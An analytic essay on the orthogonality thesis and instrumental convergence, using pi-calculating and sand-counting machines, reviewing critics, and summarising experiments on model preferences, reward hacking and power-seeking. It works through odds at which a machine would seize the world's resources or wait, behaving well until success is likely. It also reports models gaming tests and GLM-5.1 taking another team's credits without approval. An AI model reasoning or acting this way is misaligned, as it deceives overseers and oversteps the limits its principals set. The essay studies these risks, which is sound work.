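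Goertzel (2015) puts the objection better in *Superintelligence*, a review that shares its main title with Bostrom's book. He points out that nobody worries about a person's head reassembling itself into a robotic three-headed chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, although the laws of thermodynamics allow it. He asks which goals very intelligent minds will probably have in practice. He argues that the AIs people build will not be random picks from all possible minds, because they will start as systems that people design, teach and use. They might absorb human values from this contact without anyone writing the values down, although he accepts that they could also learn the wrong lessons. This version describes a process that could influence a machine's goals, and it is closer to how developers now build AI.

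### What trained systems acquire

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. They then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers and, increasingly, its scores on tasks that a computer can mark. Each stage strengthens whatever produced better predictions or higher marks, and nobody writes a final goal into the model. Bostrom's comparison between two measuring programs fits this process poorly, because developers can get a model that discusses human flourishing sensibly without writing a program to measure it. A model whose only goal was to calculate pi would be a surprising result of training on human writing.

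Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied what preferences such models acquire. They showed models pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500, and asked which outcome they preferred. The larger and more capable the model, the better a single scale of value accounted for its choices. Some of the preferences were disturbing. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States.

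Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the preferences models express can change considerably with small changes in how the researcher asks the question. A model's choice between two described outcomes is also only weak evidence of what it would do if it could bring one of them about. Even taken at face value, the preferences do not resemble those of a pi-calculating machine, because they concern hundreds of different things. They do suggest that training can produce values nobody intended, which is the possibility Goertzel allowed for.

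*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, makes a more optimistic argument. A language model given the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly complete it with a condemnation, because that is what people usually write. The paper argues that models need the values they absorb from human writing to find sensible answers at all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>2000</sup> possible 500-word answers, far too many to evaluate one by one. A model avoids this search by going straight to continuations that people would find plausible, and human values help determine which those are. The paper concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

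This conclusion goes too far. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and a method that tends to produce human-like values does not rule out other methods. The argument also rests on theory, not experiments with models. Human writing includes many liars and murderers, and a model that learns to predict it also learns how they talk. But the paper gives a good reason to think language models will usually start with values much closer to human ones than to sand-counting.

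### Assigned tasks and high scores

A machine can work on a mathematical problem without having the solution as a final goal. Suppose someone asks a language model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the task of Minsky's imaginary machine, and it succeeds. People use the same model to write software and answer questions, and they can give it a new task when it finishes the proof. So a machine could be extraordinarily good at a mathematical problem without caring only about that problem, and builders who want such results don't need to give it a final goal like calculating pi. We could not infer the machine's final goals, if it has any, from its success, because an agent with almost any final goal might do the work it is given.

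Training could also produce a simple goal in a more worrying way. Models may learn to get high scores without doing what their developers wanted. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls this reward hacking and compares it to teachers who focus on exam scores at the expense of understanding.

Developers would like a model to be helpful, but helpfulness is hard to measure, so they reward something easier to measure, such as passing a test or pleasing the person who rates the answer. This resembles Bostrom's explanation of why someone might build a pi-calculating machine. A model that came to value the score itself would have a goal no more connected to human welfare than calculating the decimals of pi. Petersen describes a simple version of the problem, in which a machine rewarded when a camera shows a large pile of paperclips learns to look at photographs of paperclips.

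Nobody would have chosen the goal of getting high scores, whereas Bostrom's hurried programmer installs the pi goal deliberately. "A high score" also means something different in each task, so a model could learn many separate tricks for passing tests without acquiring a single goal behind them. A model can also game a test without having the score as a final goal, just as a student can memorise past exam papers without valuing marks for their own sake. If training did produce a model whose only goal was high scores, it would calculate pi only while the test rewarded it.

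## What a pi-calculating or sand-counting agent would do

If both machines were built and kept their goals, neither would try to survive, own anything or hurt anyone for its own sake. Whatever each did about these things would follow from its goal and its circumstances. Bostrom derives his convergent instrumental goals this way, and the results differ for pi and sand.

### Survival, technology and resources

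A machine that calculates pi stops producing digits when someone switches it off. Since the digits never run out, it always has a reason to stay on, whereas the sand-counter has that reason only until it finishes the count. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself and change bodies, so neither machine needs to protect a particular computer as long as some copy with the same goal carries on the work.

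Better technology also keeps helping the pi machine for as long as it runs. A faster chip adds digits every year, so even one that took a century to develop could eventually make up for the delay. A sand-counter that spent a year designing a scanner to save a week would finish later, though it might accept that for a more accurate count. Bostrom allows for such tradeoffs, and even for cases where intelligence is not worth having, such as the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. He expects an agent to value becoming smarter very highly if its goals are "fairly unbounded" and it could become the first superintelligence, a description that fits the pi machine much better than the sand-counter.

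The claim that the machines would be dangerous depends most on their use of resources. A decimal digit of pi takes about 3.32 bits to store (the base-2 logarithm of 10), so if a machine has to keep its digits, doubling its storage doubles the number it can keep. In April 2025, the media company Linus Media Group and the memory maker Kioxia set a record by calculating 300 trillion digits. The digits would fill about 125 terabytes, but the calculation used a storage system of about 2.2 petabytes, nearly eighteen times as much, because the intermediate results take far more space than the answer.

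The sand-counter needs sensors, power and something to move the sand, and it may also have a use for resources beyond the island. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cares only about one small region of space would have reason to collect resources from the rest of the cosmos. It could use them to build computers that work out better plans for the region, and defences to protect it. Self-copying space probes would make this easy, because the machine would have to build only the first one. Whether it would have reason to fight people for extra resources depends on how much those resources would add and what the machine would risk.

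### When the pi machine would turn on people

In Bostrom's closing scenario, the pi machine's behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected that destroying humanity would let it calculate more digits, even though its goal would stay the same.

A calculation with invented figures shows how small a chance of success might lead the machine to try to seize the world's resources. Suppose that it values every extra digit equally. If it cooperates, it is certain to get enough hardware for 10<sup>15</sup> digits. If it tries to seize the resources, it gets 10<sup>30</sup> digits with probability *q*, and otherwise none, because people switch it off and wipe its memory. The attempt yields *q* × 10<sup>30</sup> digits on average, which is more than 10<sup>15</sup> whenever *q* is greater than 10<sup>-15</sup>. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of success is a thousand times that threshold.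 Storing 10<sup>30</sup> digits on 100-terabyte drives would take about half a million drives for every person alive, so people seem unlikely to agree to provide them.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every digit is worth the same. If the machine instead valued each tenfold increase equally, 10<sup>15</sup> digits might be worth 15 units and 10<sup>30</sup> digits 30. With failure still worth nothing, the machine would need a better than even chance of success to take the risk. Bostrom does not say which kind of machine he has in mind. The goal of calculating "as many digits as possible" implies only that more is better, not how much the machine would risk to get more.

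If the machine has a one-in-a-million chance of success today but expects even odds in ten years, it does better to wait and be helpful in the meantime. Years of good behaviour would then be poor evidence that it was safe. But if it expected people to replace it next month, it might take the one-in-a-million chance.

### When the sand machine would stop

Boracay's best-known beach is about 4 kilometres long. As rough assumptions, it is 50 metres wide, the sand is 1 metre deep, and the grains are spheres half a millimetre across that fill 60% of the volume. That gives 120,000 cubic metres of solid grain, or about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> grains. A machine that counted a billion grains a second would finish in about three weeks, and storing the total would take no more memory than storing the first 16 digits of pi.

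In a footnote, Bostrom explains why the machine might not stop once it has reached its goal, using the example of an agent whose goal is "to make 32 paperclips". After making them, the agent could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would keep testing, and keep acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected value. The sand-counter has even more to check, because missing a single grain makes its total wrong, and it may also be unsure what counts as a grain.

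Bostrom's footnote applies only if acquiring the resources has no relevant downside for the agent. Taking them from people might have a large one, because people could resist. Suppose, again with invented figures, that cooperation gives the sand machine a 0.999 chance of a correct count. If it seizes more resources and succeeds, the chance rises to 0.9999, but if it fails, there is no count at all. If the seizure succeeds with probability *s*, the overall chance of a correct count is 0.9999 × *s*, which is better than 0.999 only if *s* is greater than about 0.9991. Unlike the pi machine, which would gamble on odds of one in a quadrillion, the sand machine would need to be almost sure of success, because cooperation already makes a correct count very likely.

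However, a bounded goal may restrain the machine only while it has something to lose, which could be as little as three weeks. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt to seize resources ruins the count. But the machine might already have finished and given the total to someone for safekeeping. If it cares only whether the total is right, and it now tries to seize resources and fails, the chance that the total is right is still 0.999. Any chance of success would then make the attempt worthwhile, provided it sacrificed nothing else the machine cared about.

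An obvious remedy is to let the machine stop when it is sure enough. In an article for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Danaher describes Bostrom's replies in *Superintelligence* to two versions of this idea. If the goal is to make a number of paperclips within some range, Bostrom says a sensible agent would carry on because it would never be completely certain that it had succeeded. If the agent only has to be, for example, 95% sure, he says nothing guarantees that it would reach 95% in a way people would find natural. Danaher says he does not know what to make of this. The first reply repeats the point about the 32 paperclips. The second is weaker, because a sand-counter that was already 95% sure would have no use for a bigger computer, and the fact that it might choose a strange method is no reason to expect a dangerous one.

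If the sand-counter's goal is to keep counting new grains forever, anywhere, it becomes much more like the pi machine. It would finish Boracay and move on to other beaches, and when it ran out of sand it could crush rock to make more. It could always use more land, machinery and energy. If it valued every grain equally, it would accept the same tiny chance of success as the pi machine.

Even an unbounded goal does not always make expansion worthwhile. Bostrom says that an agent that cannot easily collect resources or turn them into something useful may do better not to invest in getting more. Rivals may already have taken what is within reach. Bostrom also says we do not yet fully understand the strategic questions facing an agent that is unsure whether other superintelligences exist. The computer that calculated 300 trillion digits of pi was no threat because it could not make plans or take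 resources.

### From "useful" to "likely"

In his exchange with Muehlhauser, Goertzel agrees with Bostrom that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, but doesn't think it follows that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thinks that inference assumes the agents are produced by something like natural selection, when engineers might design them carefully instead. He also objects that "a wide range" of goals is much less than nearly all feasible goals. Muehlhauser replies that intelligent systems will find these means because they work out plans for achieving their goals, and that if programmers added rules against using them, a superhuman machine would look for a way around the rules.

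Muehlhauser is right that a machine could seek resources without being shaped by natural selection. The pi machine would seek hardware because it could work out that more hardware would let it calculate more digits. His point about rules holds if the rules are obstacles to the machine's goals, but not if one of its final goals is to leave people unharmed, because it would then have no reason to get around them. Goertzel's complaint about the "wide range" also has some merit, since even Bostrom's examples include a goal that seizing resources would barely advance.

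The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin develops this complaint in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Extreme resources are better than none for almost any goal, but an agent that could get by on a moderate amount would rarely face that choice. To show that an agent is dangerous, one would have to show that extreme resources are better for its goal than moderate ones, and for many goals they are not. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. The Boracay count is nearly as good an example, because moderate resources already give the machine a 0.999 chance of success.

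Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the goal. He imagines Sia, who wants to count all the grains on a beach. Each grain she counts brings the world closer to her goal, but acquiring a fortune does not. This view would be a poor guide to what the sand-counter would do, because the machine would buy a sensor even though buying one does not count any grains. Sharadin accepts that resources could make a complete count more likely, but says that this argument goes back to comparing probabilities.

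He replies that nobody has shown that most superintelligences would have open-ended goals such as calculating pi, which is fair. He also replies that even if having extreme resources is better than having moderate ones, pursuing them may not be, because the pursuit is difficult and can fail disastrously. For example, he would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not chase them. Many people feel the same way, but the pi machine has no other use for its time, and if it values every digit equally, it will accept a very high risk of disaster. The second reply works better for the machine that values each tenfold increase in digits equally.

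The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that it is easy to make power useful by definition. If "power" means being able to pursue your ends effectively and without sacrificing anything, then everyone has a reason to want it, but this is uninteresting. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney defines power without mentioning the agent's own ends, as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes or of chances of outcomes. He then proves that if one choice leaves open everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take it. The result is not trivial, but it applies to few real choices, because nearly all of them close something off. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what agents with unknown goals would choose, because an agent that likes almost every outcome wants the power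 to prevent the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to bring about the few good ones.

Tarsney thinks that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that maximise expected value, unless they already had very good prospects without it or seeking it had major downsides. The pi machine would be tempted, because cooperating would get it only a tiny fraction of the digits it could get with the world's resources. The Boracay machine already has very good prospects without such power.

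David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe requires more than Bostrom's thesis, because agents would also have to pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowered humanity. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Bostrom gave the pi machine only one goal, so it has no other values to restrain it. Thorstad's example is therefore a good reason not to assume that an agent with several goals would behave like the pi machine, but it does not show that the pi machine itself would be safe.

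Thorstad also criticises a theorem that the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, with shutdown as a state it can never leave. Of all the possible ways to arrange the rewards among the states, at least as many favour keeping options open as favour shutting down. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. By the same reasoning, agents should tend to go to Dreamland. If that seems absurd, the number of states is a bad guide to what a real agent would do. The pi machine would care only about digits, so it would stay out of Dreamland unless it could calculate more of them there. Its goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown without the theorem.

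### Experiments with language models

Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said it would not and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that a language model does not treat an assigned goal as the only thing that matters, although GPT-4o only had to describe its choice, which is easier than making it.

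In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues published *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, which introduced a test called InstrumentalEval. Its 76 tasks cover deception, hacking, self-copying, evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour and pretending to be aligned. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and is asked to include any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". Another model judges whether the answer shows the behaviour being tested. None of the six categories is simply acquiring resources, although hacking and self-copying come close.

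He et al. wanted to know whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, makes such behaviour more likely. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) applied He et al.'s test to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model. The model had first learned from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse ones. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for answers that a computer could verify as correct, for instance in mathematics.

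| Stage of training | Answers showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The rate rose and then fell well below where it started. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5% after the example answers to 22.4% at the end. The exact rates are uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at step 200, though on 88% at the end. Also, the model only described what it would do, so it may have become less likely to mention such plans without becoming less likely to carry them out.

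Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested what models do when they can act. They gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In three of the tasks, the shortcut involved taking resources:

- moving credits from another team's budget without the finance department's approval
- running a job on a more privileged account that belonged to someone else
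- transferring tokens into a restricted reserve so that an audit would pass

The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. When the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, the models took it in 4 of 210 runs. This rose to 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked the official procedure. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, the models used it 7.6 percentage points less often if it did not help with the task. This fits the idea that the models took shortcuts for their usefulness, although the experiment could not determine their final goals.

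In one version of the budget task, following the official steps left a team 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the missing credits from another team and said that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 took only what it needed, much as a sand-counter with a bounded goal might. But more credits would not have helped with the task, so the experiment did not test whether a model with an open-ended goal would have stopped at 500.
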